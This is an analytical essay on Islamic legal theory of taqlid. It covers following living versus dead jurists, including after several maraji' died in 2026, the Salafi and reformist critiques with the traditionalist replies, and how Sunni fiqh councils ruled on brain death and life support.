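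Some Twelvers doubt that a layperson must follow the most learned jurist. A speaker in an Iqra Online discussion finds no evidence strong enough to show that a person's acts are valid if she follows the most learned jurist and invalid if she follows another learned jurist. He therefore sets aside all the further questions about the most learned in *al-'Urwa*. Defenders of the rule can reply that sensible people prefer the better expert when experts disagree. But sensible people also stop looking when the experts are nearly equal and the difference is hard to measure, as is roughly the case for a layperson comparing two senior ayatollahs.

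### Obligatory precaution

The rule that a follower must defer to the most learned jurist has an exception for questions on which he gives no fatwa. Suppose a follower's marja' is not ready to rule on whether a worshipper must recite a full chapter of the Qur'an after the opening one. He may say only that "based on precaution" she should, which jurists call an obligatory precaution. She may either recite the chapter or turn to the next most learned jurist, and if he considers the opening chapter sufficient, she can leave out the second. Makarem.ir's *Juridical Terms in the Book "Practical Laws of Islam"*, from the office of the Qom jurist Makarem Shirazi, also lets her turn to a jurist of equal learning.

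The jurist's wording determines whether a precaution is recommended or obligatory. If he first says that one wash purifies a dish and then adds that three would be more cautious, he has given a fatwa, and the extra washes are only recommended. If he calls something "problematic" and says no more, al-Sistani's followers should read it as an obligatory precaution. A believer who does not know these conventions could easily feel bound by a ruling that her marja' deliberately left open.

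### The case against following the dead

IslamOnline's study collects the arguments against following a dead mujtahid, most of them from Sunni works. Al-Razi argued that a jurist has no opinion after his death, because his dissent prevents a consensus while he lives, but the other jurists can form one without him once he is dead. Others compared a dead jurist to a witness who has become a sinner, because both have lost the qualification that made people accept their word.

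A better argument is that a living jurist can reconsider. Al-Shafi'i replaced most of his early doctrine, and his followers kept at most about twenty of the early rulings, or only three by al-Juwayni's count. If he had died before revising it, they might still be following opinions he would have given up. A follower of a dead jurist can never know which rulings the jurist would have changed.

Twelver writers often add that their scholars agree on this rule. Al-Qummi reported that many later scholars claimed a consensus against beginning to follow a dead mujtahid. The claimed consensus is weak evidence, since the Akhbaris disagreed and early Twelver works hardly discuss the question. Even al-Khu'i, the leading jurist of Najaf until his death in 1992, did not accept it as proof. A collection of fatwas in the magazine *Sha'a'ir* (2015) records that he still forbade the practice.

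Another reason comes from the rule that a believer must follow the most learned jurist. If dead jurists were eligible, this would mean the most learned jurist of all time, and if scholars ever agreed on who that was, his rulings would bind Twelvers permanently. Living jurists could rule only on questions he had never considered.

On the other side, Enayati Rad (2016), of Ferdowsi University of Mashhad, defends starting to follow a mujtahid who is already dead. He relies on the presumption of continuity, the principle that a known state of affairs lasts until there is reason to think it has ended. On this view, a fatwa that was valid yesterday should still be valid today, even if its author died overnight. Critics object that the jurist's opinion no longer exists, so it can't be presumed to continue. He replies that it is enough for the jurist to have given the fatwa.

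Fadlallah's office took a middle position, making it an obligatory precaution not to start following a dead scholar, which is weaker than a fatwa forbidding it. Under the usual rule, a believer who consulted Fadlallah while he was alive could have followed another jurist on this point if that jurist allowed it.

### How Sunnis defend following their founders

Most Sunnis who considered these objections still allowed people to follow the dead. They had little choice, because an ordinary person's allegiance to al-Shafi'i depends on it, as al-Nawawi observed. Ibn al-Salah reported two opinions within the Shafi'i school and said that the correct one, which people act on, permits it. Its defenders quoted a saying attributed to al-Shafi'i that schools do not die with their founders. They also compared a fatwa to testimony, which a court may use after the witness has died.

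Opponents noticed a weakness in the comparison. A witness reports what he saw, which time does not alter, whereas a fatwa depends on reasoning that its author might have revised. Al-Baqillani, al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali all rejected following dead jurists. Ibn al-Qayyim remarked that those who forbade the practice did so only in words, since they followed dead jurists in their own fatwas.

The Maliki jurist Ibn 'Arafa claimed that everyone in his time agreed that following a dead jurist was permitted, because no mujtahids were left. Al-Subki rejected this kind of claim because muqallids cannot form a consensus, which is also why al-Shawkani rejected the claim that the gate of ijtihad had closed. A more practical defence is that people need rulings whether or not a qualified jurist is alive, and that a dead scholar's careful opinion is better than none.

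The Companion Ibn Mas'ud reportedly advised anyone who must follow somebody to follow the dead, because the living are not safe from temptation. He had a point, because a dead jurist cannot change his ruling to please a patron.

The Sunni and Twelver systems differ less in practice than in their rules. Sunnis still need a living mufti for new questions, such as those about inhalers, and Twelver jurists train on the books of dead jurists. But a Sunni mufti can present a ruling as his school's, while a marja' has to take personal responsibility for his.

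### Staying with a jurist who has died

A believer whose marja' dies is in a different position from one choosing for the first time. Al-Yazdi thought she may keep following the dead jurist, but al-Yazdi's annotators disagreed among themselves. Al-Na'ini forbade it, al-Burujirdi allowed it only on questions where she had already acted on the dead jurist's rulings, and al-Hakim required it if the dead jurist was the more learned. Al-Na'ini was arguably the most consistent, because a dead jurist cannot reconsider his rulings for either old or new followers.

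WikiShia's *Remaining on the Imitation of the Deceased* gives the habits of rational people and the presumption of continuity as the two grounds for continuing to follow a jurist after he dies. The second fits an existing follower better than a new one, because the jurist's rulings already applied to her and can be presumed to still apply.

A follower who wants to stay with her marja' after he dies also needs permission from a living mujtahid. Her marja' may have taught that his followers could stay, but relying on that teaching assumes that his word still counts, which is the point in question. Al-Yazdi therefore told followers in this position to take this one question to the most learned living jurist. If that jurist lets her stay, she can keep using her late marja's manual for everything else. In al-Khu'i's manual, a person who stays without asking counts as having acted without taqlid.

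A living jurist's answer on whether to keep following a dead one can differ from what the dead jurist taught. Al-Khu'i told believers to stay with a more learned dead jurist on rulings they had learned and still remembered, and to consult a living one on everything else. His student al-Sistani drops the condition about learning. A follower of al-Khu'i who takes the question to al-Sistani, and who considers al-Khu'i the more learned, must therefore stay with al-Khu'i even on rulings she has never looked up, which al-Khu'i would have told her to take to a living jurist.

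Switching from a dead jurist to a living one is hard to reverse. ABNA's Persian service reprints answers for followers of Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic of Iran. One questioner had switched to a living jurist after Khomeini's death because he mistakenly thought Khomeini forbade his followers to stay with him after he died. The answers say that, as a matter of precaution, he could not go back unless the living jurist required people to stay with a more learned dead one and he thought Khomeini was more learned. They also relax the need for permission to stay, since no particular jurist's approval is necessary if the scholars agree that staying is allowed.

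### The deaths of 2026

These rules affected many people in 2026. Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader and a marja', died at the end of February, at the start of the war with the United States and Israel. His son Mojtaba succeeded him as leader. ABNA's Urdu service published guidance from Abbas Ka'bi, deputy head of the Society of Seminary Teachers, for Ali Khamenei's followers. Ka'bi said all the living maraji' of Qom and Najaf either allowed or required them to keep following Ali Khamenei.

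Ka'bi did not tell his readers about an important condition. Under al-Sistani's rule, a follower of Khamenei who considers a living jurist more learned than Khamenei must switch to that jurist.

Followers of a dead marja' also need a living jurist to collect and spend their religious dues, which include a fifth of certain income. Nuri Hamadani, a marja' in Qom, had given some of Khamenei's followers permission to keep following his rulings. When they asked where to send the money, he answered that paying Khamenei's son Mojtaba would discharge their duty, Mehr News reported. They could follow the father's rulings on the authority of one living jurist and pay their dues to another.

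Other followers wanted to know whether they could follow the son. Three clerics, including Ka'bi, endorsed him in handwritten notes that Young Journalists Club quoted. One, the head of the Society, said the son was certainly qualified. Another thought it better to follow him because that would unite the offices of marja' and leader. This political advantage doesn't show that he is the most learned.

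Khamenei had also issued a fatwa on nuclear weapons. In April, Sputnik's Iranian service asked whether officials were still bound by it or should turn to a living jurist, whose rulings can reflect changed conditions. It then argued that the country's survival now mattered more than any fatwa. Whether a jurist is alive or dead, changed conditions are a reason to ask the question again, so they do not by themselves cancel his ruling. Believers who stay with Khamenei still follow his fatwa, while others follow their own marja'. But the rules of taqlid were made for individuals and do not clearly determine what a state should do.

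Other senior jurists died later in the year. Al-Fayyad, one of the four leading maraji' of Najaf, died on 4 June (Shafaq News, *Iraq declares mourning after death of Grand Ayatollah al-Fayyadh*, 2026). Revue Conflits' *La mort d'Ishaq al-Fayyad* discusses whether al-Sistani will be followed there by one new dominant marja', a shared leadership or a loss of influence to Qom. The Bulgarian outlet Nova reported on 17 November that Vahid Khorasani, who had studied under al-Khu'i, had died at 105. The followers of both men had to ask a living jurist whether to keep following them.

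The death of Shobeiri Zanjani, at 98, caused a more unusual problem. Ka'bi had told boys and girls who had just come of age that they could begin by following Khamenei, who was already dead. He relied on Shobeiri Zanjani, then alive, who allowed people to begin with a dead marja' of their own time. Khamenei had held the same view, but his word could not settle the matter, for the reason al-Yazdi gave. On a related question, Shobeiri Zanjani said in Shafaqna's *Is permission obtained from the late Marja valid?* (2020) that someone acting on a dead mujtahid's permission must get new permission from a living one. A fifteen-year-old who began with Khamenei on Shobeiri Zanjani's authority therefore has to ask again, and if he asks al-Sistani's office, he will learn that he may not begin with a dead jurist at all.

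## Why did reformers and Salafis attack taqlid, and how were they answered?

Jurists who disagreed over whether to follow living or dead scholars agreed that most people must follow somebody. A few Sunni scholars attacked that assumption, and over the last two centuries their arguments have spread from books of legal theory to mosques, magazines and websites. Nearly all the critics, however sweeping their language, make an exception for people who cannot weigh the sources themselves. Much of the dispute is about how far that exception extends.

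### Ibn Hazm's question to the mufti

Ibn Hazm of Cordoba (d. 1064) belonged to Dawud al-Zahiri's school, which keeps to the apparent meaning of the texts. In *al-Muhalla*, his main work on law, he forbade everyone to practise taqlid of anyone, living or dead, and required each person to perform as much ijtihad as he could. For someone without training, this meant asking a scholar for a ruling and then asking whether God or his Messenger had said so. If the scholar said yes, the person could act on the ruling, but if the scholar said it was his own opinion, or Malik's, the person had to ask someone else.

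*Ibn Hazm Zahiri* traces Ibn Hazm's choice of school to his upbringing in the court culture of Cordoba and his refusal to let jurists have exclusive control of the law. His question does restrict jurists, because a mufti can no longer settle a matter by naming his school. The questioner no longer has to trust the mufti's legal reasoning, but she cannot check his "yes", so she still has to trust that he knows the texts and reports them honestly.

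### Ibn al-Qayyim against the schools

Three centuries later, Ibn al-Qayyim made a much longer case against taqlid in *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in*, a treatise on giving fatwas. In Damascus, where he lived, the schools were part of the state. The Mamluk sultan Baybars had established four chief judgeships, one for each school, in 1265. Bori (2015) points out in *On Taqlīd*, a review of an English translation of the text, that letters of appointment bound judges to the established doctrine of their school. Attacking taqlid therefore also meant attacking how the courts worked.

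The Humble I quotes Ibn al-Qayyim's prohibition of three kinds of taqlid. The first is following one's forefathers and ignoring revelation, and the second is following someone without knowing whether he is qualified. Few jurists would have defended either. The third is following a scholar after proof has appeared against his view, and forbidding this threatened the schools.

Ibn al-Qayyim's best argument was that people who followed the founders of the law schools without evidence were disobeying them. A Shafi'i might say that al-Shafi'i was rightly guided, so anyone who follows his path is rightly guided too. Ibn al-Qayyim agreed that al-Shafi'i was rightly guided, but replied that his path was to follow evidence, and that he told people not to follow him without it. Someone who accepts his rulings without evidence has therefore left his path.

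Ibn al-Qayyim quoted two sources to show that the founders forbade taqlid. The first was al-Shafi'i, who compared a person who seeks knowledge without proof to a man who gathers firewood at night and picks up a bundle with a snake in it. The second was al-Muzani, who told readers of his digest of al-Shafi'i's teaching that al-Shafi'i had forbidden taqlid of himself or anyone else.

The Indian Hanafi scholar al-Kiranawi (2011) answered these arguments almost line by line in *Al-Din al-Qayyim*, written in the 1930s and now in English. He thought the man in the dark was the untrained person who reasons for himself, while the muqallid walks safely behind a guide. He added that al-Muzani's warning was for readers able to tell strong opinions from weak ones. This is plausible, since laypeople do not usually read law digests, but it concedes a good deal to the critics. If the founders forbade taqlid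 to people who can weigh evidence, the ban covers many of the scholars who spent their careers inside the schools.

He answered the main argument better by pointing out that the founders were not always mujtahids. Before they qualified, they followed their teachers, and even afterwards they sometimes followed a more learned scholar when they found no proof. A muqallid who has not qualified is therefore doing what the founders did at the same stage.

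Ibn al-Qayyim also had to explain the command to ask the people of remembrance. He took "remembrance" to mean the Qur'an and the Sunna, so he read the verse as telling people to ask what God and the Prophet said. He wrote that Ibn 'Abbas used to ask other Companions only about the Prophet's words and actions. Al-Kiranawi answered that the verse specifies whom to ask but not what to ask about. He also pointed out that Ibn al-Qayyim's own book contains fatwas in which Companions gave a ruling without quoting a text.

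Another verse tells believers who disagree to refer the matter to God and the Messenger (4:59). Ibn al-Qayyim inferred that they may not refer it to anyone else, and the modern critic Zubair Ali Zai draws the same conclusion in *20 Questions and Answers About Taqlid (Blind Following)*. Al-Kiranawi replied that people refer a dispute to God by taking it to someone who knows God's law. If that were not allowed, nobody could rely on al-Bukhari and Muslim for hadiths either. This seems right, but it doesn't help much when scholars on both sides claim to have consulted God's law.

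Ibn al-Qayyim excused a layperson who follows a scholar in her own affairs, as a blind man may rely on someone else for the direction of prayer. He objected to muqallids who issue rulings for others, and so take away property or permit bloodshed based on an opinion they can't verify. Al-Kiranawi called the exception for laypeople a retraction, but it fits Ibn al-Qayyim's principle, quoted by Bori, that people may accept an opinion without proof only out of necessity.

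Al-Kiranawi also argued that a blind man who has heard the direction from a sighted man can pass it on to another blind man. This works while both blind men are standing in the same place, but a fatwa usually has to fit new facts. Al-Kiranawi himself would not let ordinary laypeople relay rulings, because they might apply them to the wrong case.

### What the modern critics wanted

Al-Shawkani (d. 1834), the Yemeni jurist who denied that anyone could validly close the gate of ijtihad, was the closest of the modern critics to Ibn Hazm. He wanted a layperson to ask a scholar for the text on her question, not his opinion of it, which would make the scholar a transmitter. He rejected the verse about the people of remembrance as support for taqlid because its context is earlier messengers, not law. Al-Kiranawi argues that this context strengthens the case for taqlid. If God sent pagans to the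 scholars of another religion over something as basic as prophethood, Muslims have even more reason to ask their own scholars about details of law.

Muhammad 'Abduh (d. 1905), the mufti of Egypt, and his disciple Rashid Rida (d. 1935) objected instead that taqlid tied Muslims to rulings that earlier jurists had made for a society that no longer existed. In 1903 a Muslim in the Transvaal, in southern Africa, asked 'Abduh whether Muslims there could wear European hats, eat meat that Christians had slaughtered in their own way, and pray behind an imam from another school. 'Abduh permitted all three. Rida, who ran the journal *al-Manar*, regarded the rules of worship as fixed by the texts, but wanted scholars to rethink the rules on worldly dealings as the public interest required.

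Al-Alwani continues this line of thought, blaming taqlid for a general intellectual decline among Muslims and calling for ijtihad in the social sciences as well as in law. But he complains about secular writers who use the word "ijtihad" to justify their own preferences. Some moved the Friday prayer to Sunday in Western countries, and others allowed pork on the grounds that farmers now raise pigs in controlled conditions.

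Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani (d. 1999) wanted every ruling to rest on a sound report from the Prophet. He was a leading figure among the Salafis, who try to follow the Qur'an and the Sunna as the first three generations of Muslims understood them. Hamdeh (2017), in *Qurʾān and Sunna or the Madhhabs?*, describes how al-Albani came across an article by Rida criticising al-Ghazali for using weak hadiths. He was impressed that someone would challenge so famous an author, and he devoted himself to hadith. Because al-Albani opposed the schools, his father, a Hanafi scholar who had moved from Albania to Damascus, eventually asked him to leave home.

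Rida's example inspired al-Albani, but their aims could lead to opposite conclusions. A hadith that seems to forbid something harmless is a problem for a reformer who wants law to suit modern life, whereas al-Albani felt bound by such a hadith once he had judged it sound. For example, he forbade women to wear ring-shaped gold jewellery, which the four schools allow, and the scholar Isma'il al-Ansari wrote a book to refute him.

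### Does asking for the proof change anything?

The critics' alternative to taqlid is ittiba', which means following a ruling together with its evidence. Al-Albani told laypeople always to ask a scholar for the text behind the answer. In his view, a layperson who does not ask is following the scholar rather than scripture.

Suppose a divorced woman asks when she may remarry, and the mufti shows her the verse telling divorced women to wait for three *qur'* (2:228). The traditionalist website IlmGate chose this example because *qur'* can mean either a menstrual period or the interval of purity between two periods. The woman has proof that she can read, but somebody still has to tell her when her waiting period ends.

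A hadith would require even more trust, because she would also have to take the scholar's word that it is sound and that no other text overrides it. The Humble I explains that a person stops being a muqallid on a question only when she knows all the relevant texts, how jurists derive rulings from them and how to resolve conflicts between them. A layperson who has asked for a proof usually knows only some of the texts, and not how to derive rulings from them or resolve their conflicts.

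Hamdeh therefore sees no real difference between ittiba' and taqlid, since the layperson has to trust the scholar to supply the correct evidence. She does have to trust him just as much, but by asking for the text she learns whether he has one and what the ruling depends on. If she later hears that the hadith is weak, she knows that she has to ask again, whereas someone given only a yes or no would not realise that the news concerned her.

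Ittiba' also works better when a verse or hadith addresses the question directly. One of al-Albani's best-known books describes how the Prophet prayed, a subject on which many reports survive. But no verse or hadith mentions inhalers, so an asthmatic who asked Cairo's muftis for their proof would get the comparison with dust and smoke. That comparison is a jurist's reasoning, and al-Shawkani would not have wanted her to rely on it.

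Al-Albani did not think laypeople could interpret the sources alone. In a lecture that Hamdeh translates, he divides Muslims into scholars and non-scholars, requires the second group to ask the first, and denies that any Salafi would tell an illiterate person to work out the law for himself. He says that scholars follow the Qur'an and the Sunna independently, and everyone else does so by following a scholar. Al-Kiranawi would seem to have little to object to in that statement. But at other times al-Albani insisted that Islam is easy to understand, and some of his readers concluded that the founders' warnings against taqlid applied to them.

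Hamdeh cites the historian Jonathan Brown, who explains that Salafis emphasised ordinary people's competence because it was the most effective way to undermine the established scholars. According to Brown, even Salafi scholars knew the claim was false.

### Trusting someone else

Traditionalists mainly reply that people who leave the schools still practise taqlid, but of less qualified guides. Al-Kiranawi imagines a critic who says that Abu Hanifa contradicted a sound hadith. Asked how he knows the hadith is sound, the critic answers that Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century hadith scholar, declared it so. The critic follows Ibn Hajar instead of Abu Hanifa, expects Abu Hanifa to have followed Ibn Hajar too, and then expects the public to follow the critic himself.

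Al-Ghazali allowed even a mujtahid to accept a hadith expert's judgment of narrators, so relying on Ibn Hajar is not wrong in itself. But judging a hadith sound does not settle the law. Abu Hanifa may have known the report and had a reason for setting it aside, and an expert on narrators may not be the right person to judge that reason.

Al-Kiranawi also uses a hadith about the harm that unqualified people can do. A traveller with a head wound woke in a state that required him to wash his whole body. He asked his companions whether he could wipe himself with clean earth instead. The Qur'an mentions this option for people who cannot find water. The companions applied the verse as it seemed to read and said no, because he had water. He bathed and died. When the Prophet heard, he said that the companions had killed the man and that the remedy for ignorance is to ask.

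The Syrian jurist Muhammad Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti (d. 2013) made the same case in a book against what he called non-madhhabism, the rejection of the schools. The book includes his debate in Damascus with a Salafi teacher, which Keller (1995) translates in *Why Does One Have to Follow a Madhhab?* Al-Buti is the only source for the conversation, so his opponent may have argued better than al-Buti reports.

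The teacher first said that every Muslim must compare the founders' positions and adopt the one closest to the evidence. Al-Buti replied that this would require knowing more than all the founders. The teacher then proposed a third category between the muqallid and the mujtahid, the *muttabi'*, who cannot derive rulings but can judge which scholar has the stronger evidence. Al-Buti rejected this category. He said that weighing evidence is the hardest part of ijtihad, so a person who can do it on a given question is a mujtahid on that question, and anyone else is a muqallid.

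Al-Buti then tested the teacher on one of the teacher's own fatwas. If a man pronounces three divorces at once, the four schools count them as three, which makes the divorce final, but Ibn Taymiyya counted them as one, and the teacher had sided with him. Al-Buti asked about a hadith in which 'Uwaymir al-'Ajlani, after formally accusing his wife of adultery, divorced her three times in front of the Prophet. The teacher had never heard of it. He admitted that he had read only books on Ibn Taymiyya's side because he did not own the others.

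This damages the teacher's claim to follow the evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about divorce. A defender could reply that the formal accusation had already ended 'Uwaymir's marriage, so the three divorces changed nothing. The hadith looks decisive to a reader who hasn't heard that reply, just as the teacher's books looked decisive to him.

Finally, al-Buti described a young man who knows almost nothing about Islam and reads the verse "wherever you turn, there is the face of God" (2:115). He concludes that he may pray in any direction, although he has heard that the founders of all four legal schools require him to face the Ka'ba. The teacher said the young man should follow his own conviction. Al-Buti asked about a father who reads that penicillin helps against infections and gives it to his sick child against the doctors' unanimous warning, and the child dies. The teacher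 said the father bore no responsibility.

The teacher's answer about the father is indefensible, and al-Ghazali had called such a father negligent and liable. But al-Buti chose cases in which the experts all agree. Salafis more often complain about a Muslim who follows his school on a point where the other three schools disagree with it and seem to have the better hadith. He is like a father who, when doctors disagree, follows one of them because his family always has.

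### Loyalty to one school

Salafis answered the translated debate in 1999 with two online articles. According to IslamiCity, the articles came from a book whose Arabic title reverses al-Buti's charge by calling partisanship for the schools the real innovation. As an example of such partisanship, al-Albani said in his lecture that some followers of the schools would not pray behind a Salafi, although their own schools allow prayer behind an innovator. He also said that nobody in the first generations called himself a Bakri or an 'Umari, after the first two caliphs.

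Al-Kiranawi offers some evidence that early Muslims did prefer particular jurists. Ibn Mas'ud gave up his own opinions for 'Umar's, and one report describes seventy Companions who settled their disagreements by adopting Ibn 'Abbas's view. But this shows only that they deferred to people they thought more learned, not that anyone had to follow just one of them.

Al-Albani's most effective story concerns a Shafi'i scholar who defended holding several congregational prayers in one mosque. Al-Albani read him a passage against the practice from al-Shafi'i's own book. The man said that Shafi'is do not go by the founder's words, because later scholars had sorted his stronger opinions from his weaker ones. Al-Albani replied that some of al-Shafi'i's opinions must then have been wrong. The man answered, "We are not Shafi'is, we are Bajuris," meaning followers of al-Bajuri, a nineteenth-century commentator.

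The Shafi'i had a reasonable point, since al-Nawawi had also warned against taking a school's doctrine from a single book. But al-Albani had a point too, because if later scholars may correct al-Shafi'i, his personal authority cannot be the reason for following the school. The better reason is that generations of jurists have checked its rulings, but that does not justify a follower in ignoring a mistake the jurists missed.

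Traditionalists disagree about how much loyalty a Muslim owes to one school. Al-Buti told the Salafi teacher that nobody has to follow one particular founder and that a muqallid may change schools. He said that if people in the late Ottoman period really did consider it a grave offence for a Hanafi to switch, as reported, the idea was complete nonsense. He also insisted that no Muslim thought such loyalty obligatory, which was too optimistic. Sajaad, a traditionalist mufti, opens his book by quoting al-Nafrawi, a Maliki who claimed a consensus that everyone today must follow one of the four founders.

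Al-Nafrawi's claim leaves people free to choose among the four schools. Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani Hanafi jurist, defends the stronger rule that people should keep to their own school. In his view, early Muslims could safely ask any mujtahid, but later jurists restricted people to one school because too many would otherwise pick whichever ruling suited them. Picking rulings this way can result in a prayer that neither school accepts, as al-Qarafi warned the man with pig's hair in his clothes.

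Usmani's argument is a good reason not to shop for rulings, but it has less force when someone wants to leave his school's ruling because he has found strong evidence against it, or wants to follow a stricter one. One pitfall of the strict position, according to the jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi, is that it requires even knowledgeable people to practice taqlid.

### Who counts as able to weigh evidence?

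Both sides agree that someone who cannot weigh the evidence must ask a scholar, but they disagree about educated people who have not trained as jurists. The founders of all four Sunni schools reportedly said that if a hadith is sound, it is their school. Al-Albani took this as permission to drop a school's ruling when it conflicts with a sound hadith. According to Hamdeh, al-Buti thought that al-Shafi'i was speaking only to mujtahids within his school, and that before acting on his words, a scholar must search the writings of al-Shafi'i and his immediate students to make sure he had not known the hadith and set it aside. This condition protects al-Shafi'i from careless readers, but it is so hard to prove he never knew a hadith that the saying could rarely be applied.

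The Damascus hadith scholar al-Dhahabi (d. 1348) set a high but less forbidding standard, which The Humble I quotes. It applies to a sharp-minded jurist who has memorised the Qur'an, a law primer and a book of legal theory, and has studied grammar and Qur'anic commentary. If he finds a well-established text on a question, and at least one great early jurist acted on it, he must follow it, and taqlid on that point is no longer lawful for him. This is Ibn al-Qayyim's third rule with two added requirements, the jurist's training and an early precedent, the second of which guards against novel readings.

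Al-Kiranawi asked for far more, relying on a report about Ahmad ibn Hanbal. In it, Ahmad would not call a man a jurist even if he had memorised 300,000 hadiths, and when the questioner reached 400,000, Ahmad only gestured with his hand. By contrast, al-Ghazali had let a mujtahid look hadiths up in a book.

Many educated Muslims today fall short of both standards. An engineer who reads hadith collections may find a report that seems to contradict his school on how to pray. Al-Buti would tell him to stay with his school or move to another, but not to rule on the report himself. Al-Albani would also send him to a scholar, because he warned his followers not to claim a level they had not reached. But he would want the engineer to choose a scholar who answers from the Qur'an and the Sunna, and to ask him what the Prophet did instead of what the Hanafis say.

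## Can a council of scholars replace the single mujtahid?

Al-Buti and al-Albani would both send an untrained Muslim to a scholar, but many modern questions require knowledge that few scholars of law have. A jurist who has to say whether a patient on a ventilator is dead needs to understand what has happened to the patient's brain. Since the 1960s, Sunni jurists have increasingly answered such questions through collective ijtihad, in which a body of scholars deliberates, often with outside experts, and issues one ruling.

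### The case for deciding together

The council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, which also ruled on inhalers, made this argument in *Iftā* (2006), its resolution on giving fatwas. The council held that most contemporary issues are complex and have more than one side, so a proper ruling on them requires a collective fatwa from a council, committee or academy.

Al-Ghazali's list already includes most of the knowledge that the resolution requires of each mufti. The resolution also requires a mufti to know people's customs and circumstances, and to consult specialists in fields such as medicine or economics before he answers.

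This last requirement weakens the argument for councils, because a single mufti can consult a doctor, as Cairo's fatwa office did about inhalers. Needing medical advice doesn't show that several jurists should vote. A better reason for a council is that jurists from different schools can catch one another's mistakes. And if al-Ghazali was right that a scholar can qualify in one part of the law without qualifying in the rest, a council can bring together specialists in several parts.

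Pooling knowledge has a limit, though. A doctor can say that a patient's brain will never recover, and a jurist can say what follows legally from a death, but whether the patient is dead is both a medical and a legal question. Anyone who votes on it has to understand both fields or take one of them on trust. Al-Ghazali allowed a mujtahid to trust hadith experts in this way, but only once the mujtahid was satisfied that their standards were sound.

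It is also unclear whether the council's members must be mujtahids. Hasan, in *An Introduction to Collective Ijtihad (Ijtihad Jama'i)*, writes that collective ijtihad relies heavily on accepting that the gate of ijtihad never closed. Al-Shawkani argued that muqallids cannot form a consensus, and a critic could likewise doubt that a council of muqallids can do the work of a mujtahid.

### Who sits on the councils and how they decide

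A 1961 Egyptian law reorganised al-Azhar, Cairo's mosque-university, and gave it an Islamic Research Academy. The Muslim World League opened a council in Mecca in the 1970s. *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (Grundmann, 2004) describes the League as a Saudi creation from the time of the kingdom's rivalry with Egypt. The Jeddah academy followed in the early 1980s, and Muslim organisations in Europe set up the European Council for Fatwa and Research in 1997.

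The Muslim World League's page *Islamic Fiqh Council* describes the Mecca body as independent and its members as a select group of eminent jurists, but does not explain who selects them. The body commissions specialists to write studies on new issues.

The statute of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy is much more specific. Each member state of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation nominates one scholar, and the academy's *Member States* lists 57 such states. The academy's governing bureau may ask a state for a different candidate. The council can also elect members from elsewhere, such as Muslim minorities in other countries, but they may not exceed a third of the total. Every member must be a specialist in Islamic law and have mastered Arabic.

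The secretary general chooses scholars and experts to write papers on each topic, subject to the bureau's approval. Outside experts may attend and speak but not vote. The council examines and discusses the papers, then passes a resolution, as it did for its 2025 resolution on AI. More than half of the members must be present, and a majority of those voting decides, with the chairman breaking ties. A resolution can therefore pass with the votes of little more than a quarter of the members.

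The statute requires the academy to keep minutes and publish its proceedings, but a resolution need not include the vote or the minority's reasons. A reader who wants to know who disagreed has to look in the proceedings.

The council also works fast. In a single six-day session in 1986, it passed thirteen resolutions on subjects as different as paper money, test-tube babies and airline pilgrims (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2024). A jurist is supposed to search exhaustively, which is hard to do at that speed unless the members have studied the papers beforehand.

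### When is a patient on a ventilator dead?

One of the thirteen dealt with life support. According to Grundmann, accidental deaths in the region, especially in the Gulf states, rose by 250 per cent between 1971 and 1976, and about half of those who died had serious injuries to the brainstem, which keeps breathing and circulation going. By the 1980s, machines could take over these functions for a time. Better anti-rejection drugs had also made organ transplants more successful, and the most useful organs come from patients whose blood is still circulating.

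Doctors told the academy that they could diagnose brain death precisely and that nobody recovers from it. They pointed to the strain on families and the shortage of intensive-care beds. Some argued that once the brain is dead, the remaining signs of life belong to a merely animal existence.

Many of the jurists suspected that doctors who wanted organs might be careless about the diagnosis. Some cited the Qur'an's story of the Companions of the Cave, whom God puts to sleep for centuries and then wakes, as a reason not to give up on someone who only seems dead. Al-Salami, a former mufti of Tunisia, replied that jurists had to revise their definitions as knowledge of dying develops.

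The council had already discussed the question in December 1985, and it ruled in Amman the following October. Its ruling, *Life-Support Equipment* (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 1986), counts a person as legally dead, with all the consequences of death, once doctors confirm either that the heart and breathing have stopped completely and irreversibly, or that all brain activity has stopped irreversibly and the brain has begun to break down. Doctors may then withdraw life support even if it is keeping the heart beating.

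The League's council met in Mecca a year later and had the academy's ruling in front of it. Its decision, which IslamOnline reproduces in Arabic, also allows doctors to remove the machines once the brain has completely and finally stopped working and a committee of three specialists has found the failure irreversible. But under the decision, the patient is not legally dead until his breathing and heart have completely stopped after the machines are removed.

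Suppose a father and his son are in a car crash. On Monday doctors confirm that the father's brain has stopped for good, but they leave the ventilator on. The son dies on Tuesday. On Wednesday the doctors switch off the ventilator and the father's heart stops.

Under the academy's ruling, the father died first, so the son inherits from him and that share passes to the son's heirs. Under the League's ruling, the son died first, so the father inherits from him. The father's widow starts her waiting period before remarriage on Monday under the academy's ruling and on Wednesday under the League's. If a surgeon removed the father's heart on Tuesday, the father was already dead under the academy's ruling, but the surgeon killed him under the League's.

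### What the councils disagreed about

*A Jurisprudential (Uṣūlī) Framework for Cooperation between Muslim Jurists and Physicians* (Stodolsky and Kholwadia, 2021) traces the refusal to treat brain death as death to the maxim that doubt does not remove certainty. The patient was certainly alive before the accident, and whether he has died is disputed, so he still counts as living. Supporters of the brain-death criterion argued that no revealed text specifies when death occurs, so jurists should accept the judgment of medical experts.

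Stodolsky and Kholwadia object that this gives doctors a decision that belongs to jurists. They rely on al-Shatibi's distinction between finding a legal criterion and checking whether a case meets it. For example, under the law, too much unnecessary movement spoils a prayer, and each worshipper judges whether he has moved too much. They argue that jurists must likewise find the criterion for death in the sources, and doctors should only check whether a patient meets it. In their view, ijtihad should start where there is no explicit text.

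The distinction is useful, but the objection is not quite fair to the academy, whose jurists did vote on the criterion after hearing the doctors. However, their published ruling gives no reasoning from the sources, so a reader cannot tell whether they derived the criterion or borrowed it.

The two writers propose their own criterion, certainty of death, on which they think all four Sunni schools agree. They cite the Hanafi jurist al-Shurunbulali (d. 1659), who noted that the Prophet died on a Monday and his Companions buried him only on the Wednesday night, and inferred that they had waited to be sure he was dead. This criterion requires doctors to be careful but does not settle what they must be certain of. A doctor may be certain that a brain has stopped and still not know whether that is death.

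They also point out that "brain death" is a misleading name, because a patient diagnosed with it may still release hormones from the pituitary gland or regulate body temperature. The academy's text requires all brain activity to have stopped. If a hospital doesn't test for these functions, a patient could meet the hospital's standard for death without clearly meeting the academy's. A family that knows only that "the academy accepts brain death" would have no reason to ask about this.

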